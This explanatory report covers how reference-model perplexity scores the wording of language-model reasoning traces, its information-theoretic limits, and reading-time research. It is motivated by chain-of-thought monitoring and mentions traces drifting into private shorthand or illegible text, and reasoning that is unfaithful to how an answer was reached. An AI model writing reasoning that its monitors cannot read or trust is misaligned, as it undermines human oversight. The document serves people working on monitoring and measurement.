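# Reference-model perplexity as a measure of naturalness in reasoning traces

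## What perplexity is and how it is computed for a reasoning trace

Reference-model perplexity measures how predictable a piece of text is to a fixed language model, usually a different one from the model that wrote it. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Many current models write out their working at length before they answer a question, and this working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Researchers who score traces by perplexity mostly want to check, with little compute, whether the working still resembles ordinary language after training has changed the model that writes it.

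### Why anyone measures the wording

Developers train reasoning models largely by outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the training makes the text that led to a correct answer more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected reward in a way that shows what this leaves out. Let π be the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over texts), x the question, z the trace and y the correct answer. The reward the policy can expect on that question is

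$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The trace appears only inside the sum, so two policies that reach the right answer equally often earn the same reward, even if one writes plain English and the other a private shorthand. The formula therefore allows the wording to drift but does not imply that it will. Sullivan and Koller found drift in two of the three small models they trained.

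People care how a reasoning trace is worded because they hope to read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the large AI laboratories, describes automated monitors that read a model's trace and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. It warns that heavy outcome-based training may stop favouring readable traces. It asks developers to measure readability, publish the results when they release a model, and consider going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model) if readability gets worse. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on that paper, Korbak adds that models already use some words idiosyncratically, and that nobody yet knows how much this hampers monitoring.

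People can check the traces by reading them, but that gets expensive. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one training setup in which each batch has 128 questions with 8 responses each, or 1,024 traces. Automated alternatives add computation. Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at ten points and had three other models guess the final answer from each fragment, for a total of thirty guesses per trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had weaker models continue partial traces for up to 1,024 tokens at a time. They also point out that measures relying on human annotators or strong AI judges are poorly suited to tight budgets.

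AI judges, or at least the traces they score, can also be unstable. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek's R1 often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into its traces before giving a coherent answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the same code with a different hosting provider and got an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30.

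Perplexity needs no rater and no judging prompt. One model, which can be small, processes each trace once.

### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A fixed procedure called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds the same amount to the surprisal, about 0.69 with the natural logarithm. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the surprisal of the text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

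That total is no good for comparing texts, because it grows with every token. The standard remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the resulting average. For a trace of T tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})\right)$$

Yue and colleagues use this formula and note that the text may come from the scoring model, another model or a person. A lower value means the scoring model would have been more likely to produce the text.

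Suppose the question is what three pens cost at 4 dollars each, and the trace is "So three pens cost 12 dollars". Treat each word as one token and invent the probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| So | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| three | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| pens | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| cost | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| dollars | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The surprisals sum to 5.63. Dividing by six gives an average of 0.94, and the exponential of that, the perplexity, is about 2.55. Suppose "cost" were replaced by a word that hardly anyone would put there, such as "gate", with a probability of 0.0001 and therefore a surprisal of 9.21. If the other five probabilities stayed the same (in a real model the later ones would shift), the average would rise to 2.46 and the perplexity to 11.65.

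The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) interprets perplexity as a weighted average of the number of ways the text could continue at each point. Its example is a language with only three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in the language. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89, although all three words remain possible at every step. The perplexity of 2.55 on the pens trace therefore means that the reference model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had faced two or three equally likely continuations per token.

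Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Engineers have mostly used it to compare models, computing each model's perplexity on the same test text and preferring the model with the lowest. In trace scoring, the model stays fixed (hence "reference model") and the texts vary. A low score then means that the model assigns the text high probability, but this isn't evidence of quality in either the text or the model.

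### Scoring a trace, step by step

The first step is to pick the reference model and freeze it. The model must predict each token from the ones before it. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* notes that perplexity is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in masked words using the context on both sides. The model's token probabilities must also be available, which in practice usually means that its weights are public. One common choice is the policy's base model, which has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions or to reason for reward. Yue and colleagues used a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way. An instruction-tuned model is the main alternative.

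Next, the reference model receives the question followed by the trace, split into tokens by its own tokenizer, which may well differ from the one the policy used.

The reference model then makes a single forward pass, one run of its computation over the whole input, and produces a probability distribution over the next token at every position. It conditions each prediction on the preceding tokens in the trace, a method known as teacher forcing, and generates no tokens itself. This makes scoring a trace faster than writing one. A model writing a 5,000-token trace must choose the tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it, but the reference model can score all 5,000 positions of a finished trace at once.

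The scorer keeps one number from each distribution, the log-probability of the token that actually came next. The question's tokens must be left out of the average because the policy didn't write them. In Hugging Face's library, the user does this by setting the labels of all context tokens to −100, a value the loss calculation ignores. The scorer can predict the trace's first token only if the question or a start marker comes before it. Otherwise, that token is left out of the count.

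Averaging the remaining surprisals and taking the exponential gives the trace's perplexity.

Long traces can exceed the reference model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, especially if the model is small or old. In Roytburg and colleagues' sample, one model's traces averaged 5,716 tokens, while GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024. Splitting the trace into separate blocks is quick, but the tokens at the start of each block have almost no context, so they appear less predictable than they are. A better method is to slide an overlapping window along the text and score only the new tokens at each step. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, the second-largest version of GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard test text with separate blocks and 16.44 on the same text with windows that advance 512 tokens at a time.

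A single trace gives little information about a policy, so the last step is to combine the scores of many traces. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, compute a perplexity for every response and then take the mean over questions and responses. Hugging Face's code instead adds up the surprisals of all the tokens in the sample, divides by the total number of tokens and takes the exponential once. Yue and colleagues plot the distribution of perplexities rather than reporting a single number. For each of two problems from a mathematics competition, they drew 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the same model after reinforcement learning, and compared the distributions.

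Anyone who reports a perplexity for traces has therefore made a string of choices, and nobody else can reproduce the figure without knowing them:

- whether the question sits in the input or the trace stands alone
- whether the reference is a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and in the second case whether the usual chat formatting surrounds the text
- whether the final answer, and the markers that open and close the trace, count as part of it
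- whether traces that end in a wrong answer stay in the sample
- whether the summary is a mean over traces, a median or a pooled average over tokens

### Predictable, natural, legible, faithful

Perplexity measures how predictable a trace's tokens are under the reference model. People who compute it usually want to measure something else, which could be at least three different things.

Naturalness is how closely a text resembles what competent human writers produce for the same purpose. The purpose matters because terse lines of algebra are natural in a worked solution but strange in a letter. Sullivan and Koller formalise a closely related idea. They posit a distribution of human language, which may be specific to a task such as mathematical reasoning, and define drift as the policy's distance from it, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions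 differ). They concede that nobody can compute this distribution, so their experiments use three instruction-tuned models as stand-ins, and they acknowledge that each of these has itself drifted by some unknown amount. A reference model in perplexity scoring is the same kind of stand-in.

In work on choosing training data, "naturalness" often means a text's average log-probability under a model. *LARK* (2026) lists a "global naturalness" score that is this average, computed under the student model that will learn from the traces. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) likewise describes naturalness-based methods as ones that pick the data to which the model is best adapted. This is a sensible criterion for choosing a student model's training data, but it measures only how well a text fits that particular model. In this report, "naturalness" always refers to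 human writing.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define legibility as whether a human can read and follow the reasoning. They have an AI judge grade traces from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout), and they say that a confused or mistaken line of reasoning can still earn full marks. Roytburg and colleagues criticize the literature for using the term inconsistently, and cite one definition based on whether a weak AI verifier can catch bad answers. This section uses the human-reader definition.

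A trace can easily be natural without being legible, or the reverse. If a model answers an English question with a trace in fluent Chinese, a Chinese reader would find nothing odd about it, but it scores 0 on Emmons and colleagues' scale because the person who asked may be unable to read it. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the house style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." Few people would write that, but a programmer can still work out that only owners can merge.

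The wording of a trace may reveal little about whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of an open reasoning model on ordinary questions with correct worked solutions, and another on the same questions and solutions, except that each question already stated the answer. The working in the second set contributes nothing to finding the answer, but its text is identical to the first set's, so any reference model given only the traces must assign both sets the same perplexity.

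Liu and colleagues test faithfulness by deleting the trace, paraphrasing it or replacing it with working from an unrelated task, then measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. Like perplexity, this test uses log-probabilities, but it scores the answer instead of the trace and uses the model under study instead of a reference model. Even so, Emmons and colleagues argue that faithfulness cannot yet be measured directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning.

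Perplexity directly measures only the first of the four properties, predictability. The others have to be inferred. Inferring naturalness assumes that the reference model's probabilities track what human writers would do on that kind of task. Inferring legibility also assumes that people can follow text to which the model assigns high probability. It is hard to name an assumption that would justify inferring faithfulness, because perplexity doesn't measure the computation that produced the answer.

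## What the score measures in information theory

A policy's average perplexity depends on how far its distribution over traces diverges from the reference model's and on how varied its traces are. Someone looking for language drift cares mainly about the divergence. The two quantities combine in an exact formula that follows from the definitions in a few lines.

### Entropy plus divergence

Take one question, and let z be a trace that the policy π writes in answer to it. Under the reference model p, the surprisal of the whole trace is −log p(z). The average of this surprisal over all the traces π might write is the cross-entropy H(π, p), and anyone who scores a sample of traces is estimating it. To split it, rewrite −log p(z) as −log π(z) + log [π(z)/p(z)]. The two log π(z) terms cancel, so the value doesn't change. Averaging each part over the policy's traces gives

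$$H(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[-\log \pi(z)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(z)}{p(z)}\right]=H(\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the policy's entropy, the average surprisal of its traces under its own probabilities. A policy that always writes the same trace has zero entropy, and the entropy grows as the policy spreads its probability over more traces. The second term is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

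Dividing the sum by the average number of tokens per trace and taking the exponential gives the perplexity pooled over all tokens. The formula holds only approximately for a mean of per-trace perplexities, because averaging after the exponential gives extra weight to the most surprising traces.

A language with four tokens shows what can go wrong. Suppose every text is one token long and the reference model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. With logarithms to base 2, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy. Here are four policies scored by that reference:

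| Policy | Entropy (bits) | KL(π ‖ p) (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.36 |
| Always writes A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Writes each token a quarter of the time | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.76 |
| Writes A 25% and B 75% of the time | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.75 | 3.36 |

If training turned the first policy into the second, perplexity would fall from 3.36 to 2 while the divergence rose from 0 to 1 bit. Anyone who took low perplexity as a sign of closeness to the reference would wrongly conclude that training had moved the policy closer to it. They would also rank the third policy last, although it is much closer to the reference than the second, which only writes A.

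The same thing happens with texts of any length. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) proves that, for texts of a fixed length, a generator gets the lowest possible score by always producing the reference model's most probable text. A generator that matches the reference model's distribution exactly scores worse. The paper is about diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right, but the proof doesn't depend on how a generator works.

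Small changes in entropy also affect perplexity noticeably. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generative Frontiers* that if the divergence stays fixed and the entropy per token drops by δ nats, perplexity shrinks by a factor of e^δ. A drop of 0.3 nats therefore cuts perplexity by 26% with no reduction in divergence. They found that entropy differences of about this size, produced by adjusting the sampling temperature, were enough to reverse the ranking of three diffusion methods.

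When engineers compare several models on one test text, each model's score is H(text) + KL(text ‖ model). The entropy of the text is the same for every model, so any difference between scores comes from the divergence. In trace scoring, the policy generates the texts, so the score also includes the policy's entropy.

### The two directions of divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. KL(π ‖ p), the term in the score, is an average over texts that the policy writes. KL(p ‖ π) is an average over texts drawn from the reference:

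$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{\pi(z)}\right]$$

The second quantity, KL(p ‖ π), is infinite for the policy that always writes A. The reference produces B a quarter of the time, and the logarithm of 0.25 divided by the policy's probability of B grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the policy instead wrote B, C and D 1% of the time each, KL(p ‖ π) would be only 1.59 bits.

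*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) matches the two directions of KL divergence to two kinds of error, with human text as p. KL(π ‖ p) grows large when a generator writes things that people would hardly ever write, and KL(p ‖ π) rises when it fails to write things that people do write. Zero probabilities in language models come mostly from common sampling methods, which discard all but the most likely tokens at each step. Zeros can make either divergence infinite, so *MAUVE* compares each distribution with mixtures of the two and combines the results into one number. The paper shows that perplexity under an outside model corresponds to a single point of that comparison.

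KL(π ‖ p) is arguably the right direction for a study of odd wording. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) proposed it as an idealised measure of how natural samples look to a human observer, assuming the observer has learned the natural distribution accurately. A person who monitors reasoning traces is in a similar position, because they see only what the policy writes and can't tell from one trace which others it has stopped writing.

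The drawback of this direction is that it lets a model narrow its output. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it penalises a model only where the model places probability, so a model can settle on one common kind of text and ignore the rest. The penalty for doing so can be small. If a policy produces only texts from a set to which the reference gives half its probability, and keeps their relative proportions, its divergence is just 1 bit for the whole text, whatever the length. Over a trace of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.001 bits per token, which would be too small to notice.

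Narrowing may even help a model solve problems. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions of KL divergence as penalties that keep a small model near its starting point during training on mathematics. KL(π ‖ p) worked better, and the paper suggests that this is because the other direction keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. So there is reason to expect that reasoning training will change the entropy term, usually lowering it, and that perplexity will move in the same direction.

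### Why the most probable text is atypical

A model's most probable text gets the best score, but ordinary text does not come close to that score because less probable texts are far more numerous. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most likely single sequence is 100 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are more than 10^28 such sequences and only one with all heads, so a person who flips the coin will in practice always see a mixture.

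The all-heads sequence has an average surprisal of 0.74 bits per flip, while the coin's entropy is 0.97 bits. Information theorists define the typical set as the sequences whose average surprisal is within a small tolerance of the entropy. For long sequences from a well-behaved source, this set contains nearly all the probability, and the single most probable sequence usually falls outside it. The same is true of the four-token language. A string of 1,000 tokens drawn independently from the reference will almost certainly have a perplexity near 3.36, whereas a string of 1,000 As has a perplexity of 2.

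The classical theorem assumes a source whose statistics don't change over time and can be learned from one long sample. Language models don't meet those conditions, partly because their texts end. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version that doesn't need them. When a model generates a long text, its average surprisal on that text approaches the average entropy of its next-token distributions over the same text. In the paper's tests with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, self-generated texts stayed within two standard deviations of that value. Many of the very long ones were repetitive or ungrammatical, so a text can be typical of a model and still be badly written.

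Meister, Pimentel and colleagues apply a stricter form of this idea to human language, in which it holds at every word. They hypothesize that in natural-sounding text, each word's surprisal is close to the entropy of the distribution over possible next words at that point. A writer following this pattern chooses less predictable words where the context leaves more choice. When the researchers scored human-written text from three generation tasks, the gap between surprisal and entropy clustered around zero.

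Their sampling method, locally typical sampling, enforces the pattern. At each step it computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy. It then keeps tokens from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches a threshold, and samples from those. In the four-token language the entropy is 1.75 bits, so B (2 bits) ranks ahead of A (1 bit). With a threshold of 0.2, one of the settings they tried, the method keeps only B and discards A, the most probable token.

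The method's stories are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Human raters gave them 4.13 to 4.15 on average, compared with 4.12 for stories written by people and 4.09 to 4.13 for stories from the other sampling methods, with standard errors of 0.02. The method did produce less repetition than some of the others.

Studies of how ratings vary with probability are more persuasive. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 passages that spanned a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Rated quality rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. If those passages were 30 tokens long, like those in the rest of the study, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Many of the passages more probable than this repeated themselves.

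In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) tested whether good text has surprisal close to a model's entropy. They estimated the entropy for each story prompt or news article from 100 samples, then checked how often the surprisal of highly rated texts (the human-written one and the three that people rated best) fell within one standard deviation of it. Highly rated texts fell in this interval significantly more often than random samples from the model. Texts inside the interval also had higher average ratings than texts outside it, and the worst-rated texts tended to have surprisal far below the entropy.

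### A target band and how to estimate it

On this evidence, natural text should score within a certain range. A lower score suggests that the text is too predictable, and a higher score suggests that it is too unlikely under the reference model.

Centring the band on the reference model's own entropy requires no human text, but it can put the band far from where human text scores. Mudireddy and colleagues scored an article from *Harper's Magazine* with Llama 3.1 8B, and its average surprisal was several standard deviations above the model's average entropy. Their method probably exaggerates the gap, because they computed entropy over roughly the 100 most likely tokens at each position, which leaves out the tail. Passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* scored below the model's entropy. The *Alice* passage had a perplexity under 1.08 because the model had memorised it.

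It is safer to measure human text directly. If h is the distribution of human writing for the same purpose, its average surprisal under the reference model p is H(h) + KL(h ‖ p), so the right centre for the band already includes the reference model's errors on human text. To estimate the band, a researcher would collect human-written solutions to problems like the ones the policy faces, score them with the same reference model, prompt and formatting, and take a range such as the 5th to the 95th percentile. The reference model should not have seen these solutions in training, which rules out many published answers to famous competition problems.

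Pynadath and colleagues did something similar for ordinary web text, computing the entropy of word frequencies within each human-written passage. They proposed the middle half of the results, 5.37 to 5.55, as a conservative range for comparing generators. For perplexity, they used a single target of about 17, the score of a conventional language model on the same kind of text.

A range of scores set from individual human texts is too loose for judging a whole policy. Human solutions vary widely, but the mean over a thousand traces hardly changes from sample to sample, so a policy whose mean is at the 10th percentile of individual human texts is well away from the human average. The comparison should be between the policy's mean and the human mean, with an error bar for each.

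Prose is a poor source for the band. Theories of human communication predict a steady flow of information. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) measured how evenly the writing model's own entropy was spread across the steps of its traces. On problems from a 2025 competition, choosing the most uneven of several traces gave the correct answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the most even. They did not measure human solutions, which might be just as uneven. Until someone measures them, it would be unwise to treat uneven surprisal in a trace as a sign of unnatural wording.

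Falling within even a well-estimated band is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to match the reference. The last policy in the table writes B three times as often as A and never writes C or D. Its perplexity is 3.36, exactly that of the reference, despite a divergence of 0.94 bits, because its low entropy offsets the divergence.

### Subtracting the policy's entropy

The formula suggests a repair: estimate H(π) separately and subtract it from the cross-entropy. The policy assigns a probability to each of its own traces, just as the reference does, so the policy's average surprisal on its own sample is an estimate of its entropy. For M traces, the subtraction gives

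$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\log \pi(z_i)-\log p(z_i)\right]$$

For the policy that always writes A, every term is 0 + 1, so the estimate is correctly 1 bit. For the policy that writes each token equally often, the terms are −1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C or D. These average 0.25 bits over many texts, but a sample of two As and a B would give an estimate of −0.67 bits, although a true divergence can't be negative.

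Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce this noise in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. At each position in a sampled text, they calculate the exact divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions instead of comparing only the token the policy chose. The result is never negative, and in the four-token case it is 0.25 for every sample.

They tried it on a version of GPT-2 trained to write positive film reviews, with the model from before that training as the reference. Both estimators averaged 6.76 over a set of prompts, and with one sample per prompt the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. A third estimator, popular in training software because it can't go negative, did much worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

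The repair requires access to the policy, and the log-probabilities must come from the distribution that actually produced the traces, including its temperature and any rule that discards unlikely tokens. A developer can record the log-probabilities during sampling, but outsiders who have only the text cannot compute them. The usual substitute, the entropy of word frequencies within each text, can easily be high when the true entropy is low. Franca and Tong built a generator that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order. It produces the same text every time, so its true entropy is zero. Its word-frequency entropy was 5.93, above the 5.48 of real web text, and its perplexity was 19.6, close to real text's 17.1.

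Given a reliable entropy estimate, if perplexity rises while entropy per token falls, the divergence per token must have risen, and if the reverse happens, it must have fallen. When both fall together, which is likely in reasoning training, finding whether the divergence rose or fell requires subtracting the entropy per token from the log perplexity.

The corrected number can rise because a model's wording is odd or because the model uses a narrower range of what people write. A policy that always writes A, the most common token in the language, never writes anything strange, but its divergence is still 1 bit. Similarly, a model that solves every geometry problem with coordinates, where people use several methods, will diverge from human writing even if each solution reads like a textbook. It is therefore better to report both the cross-entropy and the entropy than only their difference.

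The hardest limit to get around is that p only approximates human language. The quantity a researcher would like is KL(π ‖ h), and the error from using p in its place is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,h)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{h(z)}{p(z)}\right]$$

This is an average over the policy's texts, so the reference needs to be accurate on the traces the policy writes. Pretraining does little to ensure that, because it reduces KL(h ‖ p). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this forces a model to leave some probability on everything in its training data, which keeps its range of possible texts broad. A reference can achieve a very low KL(h ‖ p) and still give too much probability to texts that no person would write. If the policy moves toward such texts, the estimated divergence will be too small.

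If the reference is the policy's own base model, the two are identical before training, so with unmodified sampling the divergence is zero, however unnatural the base model's traces are. Once training starts, the corrected score measures how far the policy has moved from the base model, but not whether it has moved toward human writing or away from it.

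## Whether low perplexity predicts easy reading in human experiments

Perplexity would be more useful to people who monitor reasoning traces if predictable text were also easy to read. Psychologists have tested a narrower claim, that people spend less time on a word if the words before it make it likely. The claim has held up well for ordinary prose. But the effect is a few milliseconds per word, and people can read words quickly without following the argument.

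### Surprisal theory

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that the time a person takes to read a word is proportional to its surprisal. The model uses a grammar with probabilistic rules to track every sentence structure that fits the words so far. Each new word rules out some structures. The word's surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability of the structures possible before the word to the total probability of those that remain after it.

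The standard example of a sentence that misleads readers is "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most people take "raced" as the main verb and expect the sentence to end at "barn". When they reach "fell", they have to switch to a rarer structure, in which someone raced the horse past the barn and the horse fell. Hale built a small grammar for this sentence and estimated its key probabilities from a sample of parsed text. No word before "fell" has a surprisal above 1 bit (one bit corresponds to a halving of probability), while "fell" has 5.9 bits. The theory explains all of the difficulty by this loss of probability, so it needs no separate procedure for going back and repairing the sentence.

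Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, arrived at the same measure from a different assumption. Levy assumes that a person partway through a sentence holds a probability distribution over all the complete structures it might have. The next word changes that distribution, and Levy takes the reader's effort to be the size of the change, measured as the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one.

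Let P_k(T) be the probability of structure T after k words, and let w be the next word. Structures that don't fit w drop to zero, and the others scale up in proportion, from P_k(T) to P_k(T)/P_k(w). The ratio of new to old probability is therefore 1/P_k(w) for every surviving structure, and the divergence reduces to one term:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{k+1}\,\|\,P_k)=\sum_T P_{k+1}(T)\log\frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)}=-\log P_k(w)$$

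Suppose a reader is considering three structures with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the next word fits only the last. The divergence between the reader's probabilities before and after the word is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits, which is also the word's surprisal.

According to surprisal theory, grammar and meaning affect a word's difficulty only through its probability, which is why Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck". Two models with different internal workings predict the same difficulty if they assign the same probabilities to words, so researchers can use a language model that has no explicit grammar. The theory is also the best available argument for using perplexity to measure reading effort. If effort is proportional to surprisal at every word, then average effort per word is proportional to average surprisal, which is the logarithm of per-word perplexity.

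### How researchers measure reading time

In eye-tracking experiments, a camera records where people look as they read. The usual measure is gaze duration, the total time the eyes rest on a word before they first leave it. In self-paced reading, participants see one word at a time and press a key to reveal the next. The time between presses counts as the reading time.

Short, common words are both more predictable and quicker to read, so a correlation between surprisal and reading time could simply reflect word length and frequency. Researchers therefore fit two regressions. The baseline predicts each word's reading time from its length and frequency, and the second adds surprisal. If the second predicts better on words that neither was fitted to, surprisal carries information that length and frequency don't. Both regressions normally include the properties of the previous word or two, since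 difficulty with one word often slows people on the next.

This procedure yields two numbers. The improvement in prediction measures how well a particular language model's surprisals fit human reading, and the coefficient on surprisal gives the size of the effect in milliseconds per bit.

### The large studies

Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, estimated that reading time in English increases by 3.75 milliseconds per bit of surprisal. They calculated surprisal with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words by counting how often the sequences occur in a corpus.

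*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) extended the test beyond English to languages from five families, including Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language read twelve simplified encyclopedia-style articles, with the same content in every language. Surprisals from a large multilingual model improved the prediction of gaze duration in all eleven languages. Each additional bit of surprisal was associated with 2 to 4 milliseconds more gaze duration on the word itself and up to 2 milliseconds more on the next word. The effect was smallest in Hebrew.

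Wilcox and colleagues also found a weaker effect of entropy. People tended to spend longer on a word if the context left many possibilities open, even after the regression accounted for how surprising the word was. Surprisal alone therefore doesn't capture every effect of predictability on reading.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much reading time lower perplexity saves. Halving the perplexity per word lowers the average word's surprisal by one bit, which should save 2 to 6 milliseconds per word, or 2 to 6 seconds over 1,000 words. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports that people generally spend under 250 milliseconds on a word the first time through, so a first pass over 1,000 words would take up to about four minutes. The estimated saving assumes that word length and frequency stay fixed. Text with lower perplexity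 often has shorter and more common words too, which people read faster still, but measuring word length and frequency doesn't require a language model.

*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) combined six English datasets, with more than 2.2 million data points, to find the shape of the relationship between a word's probability and its reading time. One theory holds that people process likely words partly in advance, so reading time should fall in a straight line as probability rises. It should then hardly matter whether an unlikely word had a probability of 0.001 or 0.0001. Surprisal theory implies that this tenfold drop slows reading as much as a drop from 0.1 to 0.01. As the review *Prediction in reading* explains, if the relationship is logarithmic, the change in reading time depends on the ratio between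 two probabilities, not the difference.

Whether reading time follows surprisal or raw probability matters for perplexity. Improbable words contribute heavily to average surprisal, so if reading time followed raw probability, much of what raises perplexity would barely slow readers. Shain and colleagues tried regressions based on raw probability and on surprisal raised to powers from one half to two. Plain surprisal predicted reading time best overall, and a regression that could fit any curve did no better. The margins between neighbouring powers were small, though, and a steeper curve fitted better when the surprisals came from the two largest models.

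The main evidence that reading time is linear in word probability came from a self-paced reading experiment that Brothers and Kuperberg published in 2021. *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*, a 2026 eye-tracking replication, found a logarithmic relationship instead. FORRT's replication database lists it as a failure to reproduce the original result, under the entry *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*.

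### Why better models fit readers worse

Among the small language models of the 2010s, those with lower perplexity on ordinary text were better stand-ins for a reader's expectations, in that their surprisals predicted reading times better. Among larger models, those with lower perplexity predict reading times worse.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared how well surprisal from 17 language models predicted human reading times. The models came from three families and ranged from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and the other came from ten people whose eye movements were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and the predictions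 got worse as the models grew. Shain and colleagues also found that the smallest GPT-2 predicted them better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

Oh and Schuler found that the larger models' surprisals were especially poor predictors of reading times for names, other nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than predicted. After "Elvis", a language model can easily predict "Presley", but people take longer over a famous name than over a common noun such as "singer", because the name calls up associations. On the affected nouns and adjectives, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower under the largest model than under the smallest. The regressions partly compensated with a larger coefficient for surprisal, which made them overestimate reading times for function words such as conjunctions.

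Their explanation is that large models have memorised so much text that they predict rare words better than any person could. The same mismatch could arise when a monitor reads a reasoning trace. A large reference model trained on thousands of similar proofs may easily predict the name of an obscure theorem, while a reader who has never heard of the theorem would stop at it.

Michaelov and Levy suggest instead that eye movements mostly reflect short-range word statistics, so models fit reading times worse as they learn to use more of the context. In the Provo Corpus, a record of 470 people reading 55 passages, reading times correlated most strongly with the frequency of single words and of word pairs. The correlation weakened steadily for sequences of three, four and five words.

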